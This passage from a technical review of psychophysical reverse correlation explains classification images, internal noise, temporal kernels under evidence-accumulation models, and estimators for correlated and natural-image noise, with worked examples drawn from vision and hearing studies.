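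People detected 82% to 89% of targets when the cue was correct and 65% to 73% when it was wrong. Their images were stronger at the cued location, but after rescaling, the difference in shape between the two locations was not statistically significant. With limited data, this doesn't prove that the shapes were identical. Eckstein and colleagues therefore put the measured shapes into a simulated observer that weighted both locations equally, to see how large a cueing effect the differences in shape could cause:

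| Observer | Measured cueing effect (percentage points) | Effect predicted from shape alone | Estimated weight on cued location |
|---|---|---|---|
| O.C. | 11 | 2 | 0.76 |
| K.C. | 16 | 0 | 0.80 |
| K.F. | 19 | −2 | 0.84 |
| A.H. | 23 | −4 | 0.88 |

The differences in shape were too small to explain the effect, and for two people they were in the wrong direction. The weights in the last column come from simulations that related the strength of the images to the weights in the formula. They are close to the ideal value of 0.8, and people with larger weights had larger cueing effects.

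This is good evidence against a change in the template as the main cause, but the images alone don't show how the weighting works. An observer who attends to only one location per trial, choosing the cued one 80% of the time, would produce similar images. Eckstein and colleagues reject this model because it predicts a cueing effect of about 45 percentage points, far more than they measured. Greater internal noise at the uncued location would also weaken the image there without changing its shape. They didn't measure internal noise separately for each location, but the weighting model predicts an effect of about the right size without assuming that the noise differs, so it is the simpler explanation.

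At both locations, the templates were generally narrower than the ideal one, which has the same shape as the blob. Most also had a dark surround. People therefore gave little weight to broad changes in brightness. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that this is partly because human vision is less sensitive to coarse patterns.

### Matching a template to a range of orientations

In a standard model of early vision, the brain analyses images through channels, each tuned to a fixed range of orientations and spatial frequencies. *Evidence for adjustable bandwidth orientation channels* tested whether people can adjust the range of orientations they use to suit a target. The targets were patches of random noise, filtered to contain only orientations within a certain range around horizontal, and they appeared in white noise. The computer drew a new target on every trial, so no fixed pattern of light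 and dark could match them all. The ideal observer instead measures the stimulus's power within the target's range of orientations.

Suppose the target's power is spread over N frequency components. The ideal observer adds the power of all N components, and the random variation in this sum grows with √N. The target's power at threshold therefore also grows with √N. Contrast is proportional to the square root of power, so the contrast threshold grows with the fourth root of N. A target with sixteen times as many components needs twice the contrast.

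Three people closely followed the fourth-root rule for ranges from 8° to 180°, with an efficiency of 20% to 40%. This suggests that they combined information from the whole range, but it doesn't show that they adjusted the range they used. In earlier experiments with targets that varied in spatial-frequency range, people followed the same rule although their classification images kept the same bandwidth. Simulations showed that a model with fixed channels could also produce the rule.

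Two of the three people then completed 2,500 trials with each of three target ranges, at a contrast that let them answer about 75% of trials correctly. This time the images, computed from the power spectra of the noise, were consistent with a range of orientations that widened to match the target. The images also contained negative weights for uninformative orientations or frequencies, where the ideal observer's weights are zero.

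The images show that the range of influential orientations changed with the task, but not how the brain produced the change. A person could widen a single filter or add the outputs of a larger number of narrow, fixed filters, and the hypothesis of adjustable channels covers both. The negative weights are also ambiguous, because extra power at irrelevant orientations may count as evidence against a target or may reduce the response through gain control, as in Neri's model. Only two people were tested, so it is unclear how common the adjustment is.

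### Practice, templates and internal noise

Practice can make a person more efficient by improving the template or by reducing internal noise. Gold, Sekuler and Bennett (2004) tried to separate these causes in *Characterizing perceptual learning with external noise*, using three experiments with unfamiliar faces and blob-like textures.

In the first experiment, people saw one of ten faces or one of ten textures in noise and identified it. Two people did each task, with 775 trials per daily session. The analysis relied on a simple equation for the signal energy a person needs to reach 50% correct:

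E = k(Nₑ + Nᵢ)

Nₑ is the strength of the external noise, and Nᵢ is the amount of external noise that would have the same effect as the person's constant internal noise. A fall in Nᵢ reduces the threshold mainly when the external noise is weak, while a fall in k reduces it by the same proportion at every noise level. Practice reduced k by a factor of about 4 for faces and 2 to 3 for textures. Nᵢ hardly changed, apart from a small decrease in one person.

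A lower k can still result from either better use of the stimulus or a drop in the internal noise that grows in proportion to the stimulus. The second experiment therefore measured how consistently people answered when shown each stimulus twice. In strong external noise, the threshold is proportional to 1 + m, where m is the variance of the internal noise divided by that of the external noise. One person learning the textures began with an m of 2.0, so eliminating all internal noise would have cut the threshold only to a third. The threshold fell by a factor of 14, so most of the improvement must have come from better use of the stimulus.

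Gold and colleagues conclude that internal noise stayed virtually fixed throughout training. Their estimates from the first and last sessions make that claim look too strong:

| Observer and task | m in first session | m in last session | Threshold fell by a factor of | Factor explained by the fall in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSW, faces | 11.3 | 4.1 | 8 | 2.4 |
| LCK, faces | 18.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
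| LAP, textures | 2.0 | 1.1 | 14 | 1.5 |
| SKH, textures | 2.9 | 1.9 | 12.5 | 1.3 |

The last column is the ratio of 1 + m in the first session to 1 + m in the last. The estimate of m fell by at least two standard errors for all four people. The estimates varied from session to session, so comparing only the first and last may exaggerate the trend. The fall in m would explain only a small part of the learning for textures, but more than half of it for LCK, who learned the faces.

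The third experiment used classification images to look for changes in the template. People chose between two new faces or two new textures over 12 sessions of 800 trials. Thresholds fell by a factor of about 3 for faces and 5 for textures. Classification images from single sessions were too noisy to read, so Gold and colleagues pooled the first six sessions and the last six. The correlation between the classification image and the ideal template rose from the first half to the second for both people in each task, significantly so in three of the four cases.

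Random error is enough to explain the low correlations, which Gold and colleagues attribute to parts of the stimulus that people ignored, because each image had 65,536 pixels and was estimated from 4,800 trials. According to the formula for S, even an observer who used the ideal template would produce an image that correlated with that template at only about 0.20 without internal noise, or 0.12 if the internal noise had twice the variance of the external noise.

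For the same reason, a rising correlation doesn't prove that the template improved. Lower internal noise makes the classification image less noisy, so its correlation with the ideal template rises even if the observer's template stays the same. Halving 1 + m would double S and raise such a low correlation by about 40%. The third experiment didn't measure internal noise, so the evidence for better templates comes mainly from the size of the improvements in the second experiment.

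The classification images do give some information about the templates. The textures varied only coarsely, between two and four cycles per image, and the classification images of one person who learned them showed that this person relied almost entirely on that range. In *Perceptual learning of oriented gratings as revealed by classification images*, Dobres and Seitz (2010) later applied the method to learning with striped patterns and recommended using it alongside the usual measures of performance.

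### Predicting efficiency from the image

For a linear observer, efficiency is the product of two factors:

efficiency = (correlation between the observer's and ideal templates)² × σN²/(σN² + σZ²)

An experimenter can estimate the first factor from the classification image and the second from repeated trials, then compare their product with the person's measured efficiency. A clear mismatch means the linear model leaves out something important.

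The first factor is often called *sampling efficiency*. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* warns that errors in the classification image can strongly affect estimates of it. If a person uses the ideal template but the estimated image has a correlation of only 0.9 with that template, the sampling efficiency will seem to be 81% instead of 100%.

Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2005), in *Classification images predict absolute efficiency*, showed that the classification image of a noisy linear observer contains enough information to recover the observer's efficiency. The formula for k in the theory section explains why this is possible. Internal noise shrinks the image by the same factor as it shrinks d′. Let the image be the mean noise on "A" trials minus the mean noise on "B" trials, for trials with one of the signals. Then

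d′ = (image · signal difference) × p_A p_B / [σ² φ(b)]

On trials without a bar, the bar observer from the first section has an expected image weight of 1.02 at the middle pixel, the only one where the signals differ. The proportions of "yes" and "no" answers are 0.38 and 0.62, and φ(b) is 0.38. The formula gives a d′ of 0.63, which matches the direct calculation. The formula adds up the pixels without squaring them, so random errors tend to cancel and do not systematically lower the estimate.

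For a nonlinear observer, the prediction can be badly wrong. The simulated observer with five templates had 95% hits and 29% false alarms, a d′ of about 2.2, but the d′ predicted from its image on trials without a bar would be only 0.86. On those trials, the noise at all five positions affects the answer equally, so the image gives little information about how well the observer detects a strong bar in the middle.

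Murray and colleagues tested people on a contrast discrimination task and a shape discrimination task. Linear predictions from the classification images generally matched people's efficiency well, but people were consistently more efficient than predicted, by about 13%. Of the several plausible nonlinearities they tried, only a form of uncertainty about phase could explain the gap. Conrey and Gold (2009) also found that linear classification images underestimated efficiency when people recognised striped patches and three-dimensional objects, and they attributed this to nonlinear processing.

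A successful prediction can show that a template accounts for performance in one kind of noise, but not that the underlying mechanism is linear. In Neri's 2015 experiments on detecting vertical stripes, a linear template followed by internal noise accurately predicted people's efficiency. It also agreed with their answers about as often as one could expect given their internal noise. But no single linear template fitted all four kinds of noise, and the gain-control model agreed with people's answers about as well.

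### Do people compare the two stimuli?

Analyses of forced-choice experiments usually assume the *difference rule*, under which people choose the stimulus with the larger decision variable. Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, tested this rule against three alternatives. A person might ignore one stimulus. They might decide separately what each stimulus was and guess if the two decisions conflict. Or they might compare the stimuli but guess whenever the difference is small.

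To distinguish these rules, Pritchett and Murray multiplied each person's classification image by each stimulus and summed the products, which gave two estimated decision variables per trial. They plotted how often the person chose a given answer for every combination of the two values. Under the difference rule, the boundary between the answers is diagonal. If the person ignores one stimulus, the boundary is vertical or horizontal. If they judge each stimulus separately, the plot divides into four quadrants, and they guess in two of them. If they guess when the difference is small, the guesses form a diagonal band in the middle. Internal noise and errors in the classification image blur all these boundaries.

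Pritchett and Murray proved that the classification image for forced-choice tasks estimates the observer's template without bias under any of the four rules, as long as the observer applies one linear template to each stimulus. The argument is therefore not circular, even though experimenters had justified the classification image for these tasks by assuming the difference rule.

In the first experiment, each trial showed a small dark disk and a small light disk in white Gaussian noise, one after the other at the centre of gaze, and the person reported which disk came first. Three people each completed 9,900 trials, at a difficulty that gave about 71% correct answers. All three plots had a diagonal boundary.

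Pritchett and Murray compared the models with the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. For the first person, it was 793 for the difference rule, 795 for the difference rule with a guessing band, 1,093 for separate decisions and 2,527 for ignoring one stimulus. The models ranked in the same order for the other two people.

The best estimate of the guessing band's width was zero for all three people, but the 95% confidence intervals extended to 0.29, 0.25 and 0.00. The blur in the plots had a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the same scale, and a band 0.30 wide would be practically invisible. So the experiment rules out only a wide guessing band.

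The second experiment gave a different result. Pritchett and Murray reanalysed about 10,000 trials from each of nine people in the contrast-increment experiments that Murray, Bennett and Sekuler published in 2002. Two disks appeared at the same time, half a degree to the left and right of the centre of gaze, and the person chose the brighter one. The plots were again symmetrical about the diagonal, but the boundary was sharp when both decision variables were high and gradual when both were low. The uncertain region was roughly triangular, and its sides met at an average angle of 49°. None of the four rules predicts this shape.

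Intrinsic uncertainty gives a difference between two low values less influence than the same difference between two high ones. Suppose a person monitors the disk and one irrelevant position on each side, and chooses the side with the largest value. The irrelevant positions happen to give 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right. If the disks give 3 on the left and 2 on the right, the person chooses the left. If the disks give −1 and −2, the left disk is still ahead by 1, but the person chooses the right because the largest value is now the 1 from the irrelevant position there.

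Pritchett and Murray simulated observers who followed the difference rule but also monitored one, two or eight irrelevant positions. Monitoring even one produced triangular regions much like those found in people. The regions might instead arise because the visual system discards signals below a threshold, or because internal noise is greater when signals are weak, and the plots don't distinguish between these explanations. Which one is correct matters for interpreting the classification image, because uncertainty about position would also blur it.

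## Experiments that follow the human decision over time

In most of the experiments so far, the noise stayed still while the person looked at it, so the classification image had no time axis. If the computer draws new noise for every frame of a short film, the same averaging gives a *temporal kernel*, which shows how strongly each moment of the stimulus influenced the person's answer.

A common task uses a cloud of dots in which some dots move together and the rest jump at random. The person reports whether the net motion was to the left or to the right. Even if no dots move together on purpose, some frames happen to contain a little more rightward motion and others a little more leftward motion. If s(t) is the rightward motion at time t, the temporal kernel is

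K(t) = mean s(t) on "right" trials − mean s(t) on "left" trials

If an observer takes a weighted sum of all the frames and compares it with a criterion, frames can be treated like pixels, and the kernel is proportional to the weights. Many researchers estimate the kernel by logistic regression instead of averaging.

Temporal kernels often fall during the trial, which means that early frames influenced the choice more than later ones. This can happen because people give early frames more weight or because they make up their minds before the later frames appear. Researchers often interpret it as greater weight on early evidence. *Non-monotonic Temporal-Weighting Indicates a Dynamically Modulated Evidence-Integration Mechanism*, for example, reports a primacy bias in brightness judgments, with the first part of 1-second and 2-second trials influencing people's choices more than the second part.

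### Ten frames of equal weight

Suppose a stimulus has ten frames, and the observer gives equal weight to every frame shown before the decision and none to later frames. The observer decides after frame 4 on half of the trials and after frame 10 on the other half. Frames 1 to 4 influence every answer, while frames 5 to 10 influence only half of them. The kernel is therefore lower for the later frames, even though the weight did not change before the decision.

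If a coin toss determines whether the observer stops after four frames or ten, the kernel is 0.65 for frames 1 to 4 and 0.25 for frames 5 to 10. These values assume a noise standard deviation of 1 per frame and no internal noise. The later value is less than half the earlier one because each frame has more influence on a total of four frames than on a total of ten.

Real observers probably don't stop at random. If they stop once the evidence is strong enough, the trials that end at frame 4 are mostly those in which the first four frames agreed, while in longer trials the early frames tended to cancel each other out. This selection changes the exact heights, so the stopping times alone aren't enough to calculate them.

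### Accumulating evidence to a bound

In *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* (2018), Okazawa, Sha and colleagues analysed this kind of stopping with the *drift diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions. In the model, the observer multiplies the stimulus at each moment by a weight w(t), adds internal noise and adds the result to a running total. The observer chooses "right" when the total reaches an upper bound, +B, and "left" when it reaches a lower bound, −B.

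The bound alone does not distort the kernel if the person responds at the moment of decision and the analysis at time t includes only trials that are still running. When there is no net motion, a running total of v has this probability of ending at the upper bound:

P("right") = (B + v) / 2B

This is a straight line, so a frame that adds w(t)s(t) to the total raises the probability of "right" by w(t)s(t)/2B, whatever the total was before. Averaging the stimulus over "right" trials gives w(t)σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of the stimulus. "Left" trials give the same value with its sign reversed, so

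K(t) = 2σ² w(t) / B

The proof assumes an unbiased observer, a constant bound and steps that are small compared with the bound. The result does not depend on internal noise, which shrinks an ordinary classification image but here only changes how soon the total reaches a bound. The kernel is smaller when the bound is higher, as it is for a cautious person who waits for more evidence.

A simple version of the model shows what happens when the analysis includes frames that came after the decision. Each frame adds +1 or −1 to the total with equal probability, and the bounds are at +2 and −2. After two frames, half of the trials have reached a bound and the others are back at zero, where the process starts again. The kernel depends on the experiment:

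| Experiment and trials included | Frames 1–2 | Frames 3–4 | Frames 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate response, trials still running | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Response two frames after the decision, trials still running | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Six frames on every trial, all trials | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Only the first row shows the constant weight correctly. In the second row, some trials are still running after the observer has decided. In the third, the experimenter fixes the viewing time, so the stimulus continues after the decision, and the kernel falls as more trials reach a bound.

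### Aligning trials to the stimulus or to the response

The kernels in the table are aligned to the start of the stimulus. If people respond when ready, researchers can also align kernels to the response and count time backwards from it. In the simple model with immediate responses, every "right" trial ends with two frames of +1, and every "left" trial with two frames of −1. All earlier pairs of frames cancelled, or the trial would have ended sooner. The response-aligned kernel is therefore 2 for the last two frames and 0 before them, even though the same observer's stimulus-aligned kernel is flat.

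That rise results from how the trials were selected. A decision happens when a fluctuation pushes the total over the bound, so the frames just before the decision must favour the chosen side on average.

People also need time to see the stimulus and to move, which researchers call *non-decision time*. This delay varies from trial to trial, so the experimenter can't tell exactly when the decision was made or correct for the delay by removing a fixed number of frames. Okazawa and colleagues simulated a million trials for each setting of the model, typically with a mean delay of 300 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 100. With a constant weight, the stimulus-aligned kernel fell steadily. The response-aligned kernel rose to a peak and then dropped to zero before the response, because the last frames came too late to affect the decision.

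Maruyama, Sato and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse-Correlation Analysis of Real-Time Perceptual Decision for Dynamic Visual Stimuli*, found such a peak 300 to 400 milliseconds before the button press when people judged the average tilt of a changing texture. A bound and a delay could produce this peak even if people gave those frames no extra weight.

Stimulus-aligned results need the same caution. *Audiovisual decision making and sensory evidence weighting is not affected by impulsivity* reports that early evidence contributed strongly, using profiles that extend to the time when 75% of trials had finished. By then, people may already have decided on many of the remaining trials, which would lower the late part of the profile even if they weighted early and late evidence equally.

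### Two tasks with human observers

Okazawa and colleagues tested the model on people in two tasks. In the first, 13 people judged the direction of moving dots and answered with an eye movement as soon as they were ready. The researchers computed the kernels from 3,389 trials with no net motion, using filters tuned to the two directions to measure the chance motion in each trial.

The model had a constant weight and four parameters: the height of the bound, the sensitivity to motion, and the mean and standard deviation of the delay. Okazawa and colleagues fitted these to each person's choices and response times, then simulated 100,000 trials to compute the kernels the model predicted. These matched the fall in the stimulus-aligned kernel and the peak in the response-aligned one, with an R² of 0.57. The match is good evidence that a constant weight can explain the main shape of the kernels,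 because the fit did not use the moment-to-moment stimulus fluctuations from which the kernels are computed.

In the second task, nine people decided which of two faces a stimulus resembled more. The eyes, nose and mouth varied independently between the two faces, changing every 107 milliseconds. Masks between the images hid the changes, and people reported seeing a single face on each trial. The kernels came from 3,530 trials in which the features were, on average, halfway between the two faces.

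The eyes had the largest kernel. All three kernels fell after stimulus onset and peaked a few hundred milliseconds before the response. A model with one constant weight per feature reproduced them with an R² of 0.74. This match is a weaker test of the model than the match in the first task, because this time the fit used the fluctuations.

Okazawa and colleagues also let the weights change over time, either linearly or along a simple curve. This did not significantly improve the fits, and they classified the weights as constant for 12 of the 13 people in the motion task and all nine in the face task. In simulations, the same method recovered changing weights from a few thousand trials. Still, the average linear trend was downward in both tasks, with p-values of 0.10 and 0.09. With so few people, a modest decline in weight remains possible, but constant weights are enough to explain the falling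 kernels.

### Other ways to get the same kernel

The kernel can also rise when the weight is constant. One cause is *urgency*, a growing pressure to answer, which acts like a bound that drops during the trial. A lower bound gives a larger kernel, so the kernel grows over time.

Another cause is *leak*, the gradual loss of earlier evidence. *Counting on Thinking* (2026), which measures temporal kernels in language models, gives a formula for a simple leaky accumulator. Evidence at time t influences the total at the end of the trial, T, in proportion to

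w(t) · exp(−(T − t)/τ)

where τ sets how long the evidence lasts. If τ is five frames and all ten frames have equal weight, the first frame has only 17% of the last one's influence at the end. An accumulator without leak would have the same kernel if its weights rose along the same curve. The kernel measures only the product of weight and retention, so *Counting on Thinking* does not interpret its own kernels as estimates of leak.

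Another family of models has two competing totals, one for each answer. If each total suppresses the other, a small early lead grows, and early frames have more influence. Okazawa and colleagues combined competition, leak, a dropping bound and response delays in one model. The kernel fell over time when delays were long and the bound dropped only slightly, rose when delays were short and the bound dropped a lot, and was flat at intermediate settings. The weight on the evidence was constant over time in every case, so even a flat kernel does not prove that the decision process had no effect.

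### Separating the weight from the decision

To separate these causes, an experimenter needs to know roughly when each decision happened. The most direct approach is to let people respond when ready, record how long they take, and fit a model to the choices and response times together. The model should then predict the kernel, as it did in the motion task. Response times help because mechanisms that produce similar kernels often differ in other ways. For example, variable delays and mutual suppression both lower the late part of the kernel, but they predict different numbers of very slow responses and different accuracy.

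The size of the kernel also helps to show whether a person has become more accurate through better perception or greater caution. In the model, greater sensitivity and a higher bound both improve accuracy, but greater sensitivity makes the kernel larger, while a higher bound makes it smaller.

If the experimenter has to set the viewing time, they can vary it from trial to trial and fit a model of when accuracy stops improving. Kernels from different viewing times should not simply be pooled, because their heights differ even for an observer who uses every frame. The experimenter can also ask people when they decided. In *Piercing of Consciousness as a Threshold-Crossing Operation*, five people judged moving dots and then set the hand of a clock to where it had been when they felt they had made up their minds. They had first practised by reporting the times of sounds. These reports give an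 estimate of the decision time on each trial, but practice with sounds doesn't guarantee that people judge the time of their own decisions equally well.

None of this means that weights are always constant. Levi, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic and Dynamic Temporal Weighting for Perceptual Decisions in Humans and Macaques*, changed when the useful evidence appeared. Three people and two monkeys watched seven short pulses of motion and reported the net direction. In some sessions the early pulses were stronger on average, in others the late ones were, and in the rest all seven were equally strong. Straight lines fitted to the kernels had these slopes:

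| Sessions | People | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Early pulses stronger | −0.083 | −0.094 |
| All pulses equal | −0.013 | −0.050 |
| Late pulses stronger | 0.053 | 0.051 |

Both species shifted their kernels towards the more informative part of the stimulus, although only one of the monkeys took part in the sessions with stronger early pulses. A fixed bound can't explain the upward slopes, because with a fixed viewing time it only reduces the influence of late evidence. Levi and colleagues suggest that the observers reweighted the sensory signal, but accept that decision mechanisms may also have contributed. The experiment did not measure decision times, so a change in leak or a later start to accumulation could also have produced the upward slopes. Influence also dropped at the last pulse in these sessions, perhaps because some decisions had already reached a bound.

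### Fitting orientation and time together

In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) used a single fit to estimate both what macaques looked for and when the animals used it. They trained two monkeys to distinguish horizontal from vertical patterns and, in a separate task, to distinguish the two diagonals. Each stimulus lasted 1.6 seconds and consisted of 16 frames of filtered noise. The researchers calculated the contrast energy of each frame at 12 orientations.

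A separate weight for every orientation in every frame would require 192 parameters. Liu and colleagues assumed instead that the animal used the same orientation template throughout the trial and only changed how strongly it applied it. The decision variable is then

z = b + Σ (time weight × orientation weight × energy)

where b is the animal's bias and the sum runs over all frames and orientations. The probability of choosing the first of the two orientations is

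P = λ₁ + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) / (1 + e^(−z))

The two λ terms are *lapse rates*, which allow for answers unrelated to the stimulus. If both are 0.05, the probability stays between 5% and 95% however strong the evidence. Without them, a few careless errors on easy trials would make the fit underestimate the weights. The model has 31 parameters: 12 orientation weights, 16 time weights, the bias and the two lapse rates.

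By the end of training, the orientation weights were close to the ideal observer's in three of the four combinations of animal and task. In the fourth, one monkey mostly judged whether energy at 135° was present or absent and made little use of the other diagonal.

The time weights are harder to interpret. The viewing time was fixed, and the model has no decision bound or response times, so a low weight on late frames could mean that the animal had already decided. Lapse rates don't account for this, because an early decision still depends on the stimulus. The fit also favours smooth changes over time, which would make a sudden stop look like a gradual decline, and it doesn't allow negative time weights. If the animal relied on one orientation early in the trial and another later, the single template would blend the two.

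Liu and colleagues used the fit mainly to track learning while they recorded from V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway. As the monkeys improved, the information that different neurons carried about the stimulus overlapped more. Late in training, this overlap also grew during the trial in three of the four cases. Liu and colleagues favor the explanation that the animal's developing belief about the answer feeds back to visual neurons and affects how they respond to later frames. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* proposes a related explanation for early weighting, in which existing beliefs bias the interpretation of new evidence. If such feedback is strong, the sensory weight on a late frame depends partly on the decision in progress, and a model that treats sensory weighting and the decision as separate stages would be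 wrong even if it fitted the choices and response times well.

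## Experiments with correlated noise and natural scenes

White noise gives the cleanest estimates, but it is unlike what people see outside the laboratory. In natural scenes, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness, edges continue over long distances, and the meanings of objects influence what a person looks for. People may therefore process white noise differently from ordinary images, and a template measured in white noise would then be a poor guide to everyday vision. Photographs avoid this problem, but their pixels are neither independent nor Gaussian, so the simple average does not recover the template.

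### Efficiency in white and natural-looking noise

One compromise is Gaussian noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a natural scene. In *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, Abbey and Eckstein used noise whose power depends on the spatial frequency f:

power = C / f^β

The exponent β describes how steeply noise power falls as spatial frequency rises. It is 0 for white noise and around 2 for natural scenes, where doubling the frequency cuts the power to a quarter. Abbey and Eckstein compared noise with β values of 0, 1, 2 and 3 at the same overall contrast. Five people looked for a small, soft-edged blob. When it could appear only at a marked position, their average efficiency ranged from 35% to 59%, depending on the noise. When it could appear anywhere in a region 6.7 degrees wide and they had to click on it, their average efficiency ranged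 from 63% to 82%.

In both tasks, people were least efficient in white noise. Efficiency compares people with an ideal observer who sees the same noise, so a difference in the difficulty of the images can't explain this. In a follow-up experiment with three of the five people, Abbey and Eckstein took white-noise images that already contained the blob and filtered them to give the noise a β of 2. The filter multiplied each frequency by a known amount, so an ideal observer could undo it and would do equally well with either version. People did better with the filtered images, so they evidently make better use of the same information when the noise resembles a natural scene.

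People's weights on different spatial frequencies also depended on the task. The classification images showed that these weights were closer to ideal when people searched for the blob than when they judged a marked position. Most classification-image experiments mark the position to reduce uncertainty and simplify the analysis, so they may underestimate how well people can match a template to a target.

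The choice of noise also affects how much hearing experiments reveal. *FastACI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 12 people categorised the speech sounds "aba" and "ada" in three kinds of noise, with 4,000 trials for each kind. One was white noise, and the other two had the same flat long-term spectrum but larger slow fluctuations in loudness. A generalised linear model predicted people's answers to new trials 13.3% and 11.8% above chance for the two fluctuating noises, compared with 8.1% for white noise. The fluctuating noises apparently interfered with people's judgements more systematically, which should make the estimated template more reliable.

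### The cost of inverting the covariance matrix

Correlated Gaussian noise blurs the plain average. Multiplying that average by the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix removes the blur but can greatly magnify random error.

Suppose the noise consists of two independent patterns, a coarse one with variance 1 and a fine one with variance 0.01. These variances are the *eigenvalues* of the covariance matrix. An unbiased observer gives both patterns a weight of 1 and has internal noise with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000 trials without a signal, the difference between the average noise on "A" and "B" trials is:

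| | Coarse pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the noise | 1 | 0.01 |
| Expected difference | 1.13 | 0.011 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| After dividing by the variance | 1.13 ± 0.02 | 1.13 ± 0.2 |

The correction restores the equal weights, but the error for the fine pattern is now ten times as large as for the coarse one. If the fine pattern's variance were 0.0001, its error would be 2, larger than the weight itself. Reducing that error to 0.02 would take 10,000 times as many trials. The noise would hardly ever contain enough of the fine pattern to change an answer, so the experiment would give almost no information about that pattern's weight.

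When noise has the same statistics everywhere in an image, the eigenvalues are the noise power at each spatial frequency, and the correction divides each frequency by its power. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* shows how this correction affects a real experiment. CT scanners build images from X-rays taken at many angles, which produces noise with more power at higher frequencies, the opposite of a natural scene. Software often smooths the images to reduce the noise, leaving very little power at the highest frequencies.

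Abbey and colleagues simulated lung lesions in such noise. On each trial, a person saw two lesions side by side and chose the one with the feature that suggests cancer. Three tasks, two levels of scanner resolution and four levels of smoothing made 24 conditions. Six people without medical training each completed 2,000 trials per condition, at a difficulty where they answered about 80% correctly.

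The classification images for strongly smoothed stimuli were visibly less stable, despite coming from the same number of trials as the others. At the two strongest levels of smoothing, the estimated weights became unstable above about 0.35 cycles per millimetre, so Abbey and colleagues left those frequencies out of their numerical comparisons. They also added a small constant to the noise power before dividing, to represent the error from rounding the displayed images to 256 grey levels. Such a constant limits how much the division magnifies error, but it biases the estimate. In the example with a variance of 0.0001, adding another 0.0001 would halve both the error and the estimated weight.

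The researchers smoothed the results further by averaging the weights around rings centred on the lesion. This assumes that the template is circularly symmetric, which is reasonable because the lesions were circular. But a person who used only the left edge of each lesion would produce the same averaged profile as one who used the whole edge less strongly.

### The filters found in the three tasks

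With these precautions, the images showed different filters for different features:

| Feature to find | Main pattern of weights | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly larger lesion | Positive near the edge, mildly negative outside it | 25% |
| Less sharp edge | Strongly negative centre, positive surround | 14% |
| Darker interior | Negative centre, positive surround | 30% |

These patterns fit the tasks, because a larger lesion adds brightness at its edge, while blurring the edge moves brightness outwards. In the first two tasks, however, people gave too little weight to the coarsest patterns. CT noise is weakest in those patterns, so they carry a lot of information and the ideal observer relies on them heavily. People may underweight them because natural scenes contain so much coarse variation that it is seldom a reliable guide to small differences.

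The shape of the measured filters accounted for most of the difference in efficiency between the three tasks, but it did not explain why people were, on average, 51% more efficient with the strongest smoothing than with none. People's weights on fine detail in the displayed images increased with smoothing, even though smoothing removes detail.

To find out why, Abbey and colleagues repeated the analysis using the noise before smoothing. This treats the smoothing as part of the observer. If smoothing reduces a fine pattern to a tenth of its strength and the person gives it ten times the weight, the two changes cancel, and the weight on the original noise is 1. The new analysis also avoids dividing by the tiny noise power that remains after smoothing.

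Between no smoothing and the strongest smoothing, the total power of the weights rose by 257% in the ordinary analysis but by 43% in the new one. Their average frequency rose by 81% in the ordinary analysis and 8% in the new one. People had therefore largely compensated for the smoothing. The remaining 43% rise in power could mean that smoothing reduced their internal noise, which would also help to explain the gain in efficiency. However, the experiment did not measure internal noise directly.

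### Why photographs need more than this correction

More trials reduce the random error, but with photographs they can't remove the bias that the corrected average has when the response is nonlinear. A set of six tiny images shows how this bias arises. Each image has two pixels, with brightness measured relative to the average, and all six images are equally common. The observer uses only the first pixel:

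| First pixel | Second pixel | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 or 0 | 1% |
| 0 | −2 or 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 50% |

The second pixel tends to be bright when the first is bright, but not in proportion. It has the same average when the first pixel is −1 as when it is 0, and is much brighter when the first pixel is 1. The "yes" answers also rise mostly at the last step, so the second pixel helps a linear formula to predict them. With unlimited data, three methods give these weights:

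| Method | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 1.82 |
| Average corrected with the inverse covariance | 1 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 0 |

The plain average makes the irrelevant pixel look more important than the one the observer uses. The correction removes most of this error.

The corrected average is right for any set of images if the response rises linearly with the filter's output. If the observer became less strict and answered "yes" to 10%, 50% and 90% of the images in the three rows, these equal steps would make the second weight exactly zero. Internal noise also helps, because it turns a sharp threshold into a gradual rise. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* tested a simulated neuron whose internal noise was about 6.1, 0.61 or 0.06 times as large as the variation in its filter's output, and the correction worked well only with the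 most noise. People often have about as much internal noise as external noise, so they probably fall between the first two cases. The correction may therefore be accurate enough for a person when it would fail for a neuron with little internal noise.

### Estimators that allow for nonlinearity

Physiologists have several alternatives to the corrected average, but nobody had tested them on people until Landolfi and Neri (2025) compared five methods in *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization of human perceptual templates*. People behaved more like template matchers in some experimental conditions than in others. Logistic regression and *maximally informative dimensions* performed best. A likely reason is that both allow for a nonlinear step between the template and the answer, and neither requires Gaussian stimuli.

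Logistic regression is a generalised linear model with a logistic curve. In the example, the odds of a "yes" are 1 to 81, 1 to 9 and even, so they rise ninefold with each step in the first pixel. A logistic curve fits this exactly with a weight of 2.2 on the first pixel. Images that differ only in their second pixel get the same proportion of "yes" answers, so its weight is zero.

Maximally informative dimensions does not need to know the shape of the curve. For any candidate filter v, the researcher computes its output x for every image and measures how much the distribution of x on "yes" trials differs from its distribution on all trials:

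I(v) = Σ P(x | "yes") · log₂ [P(x | "yes") / P(x)]

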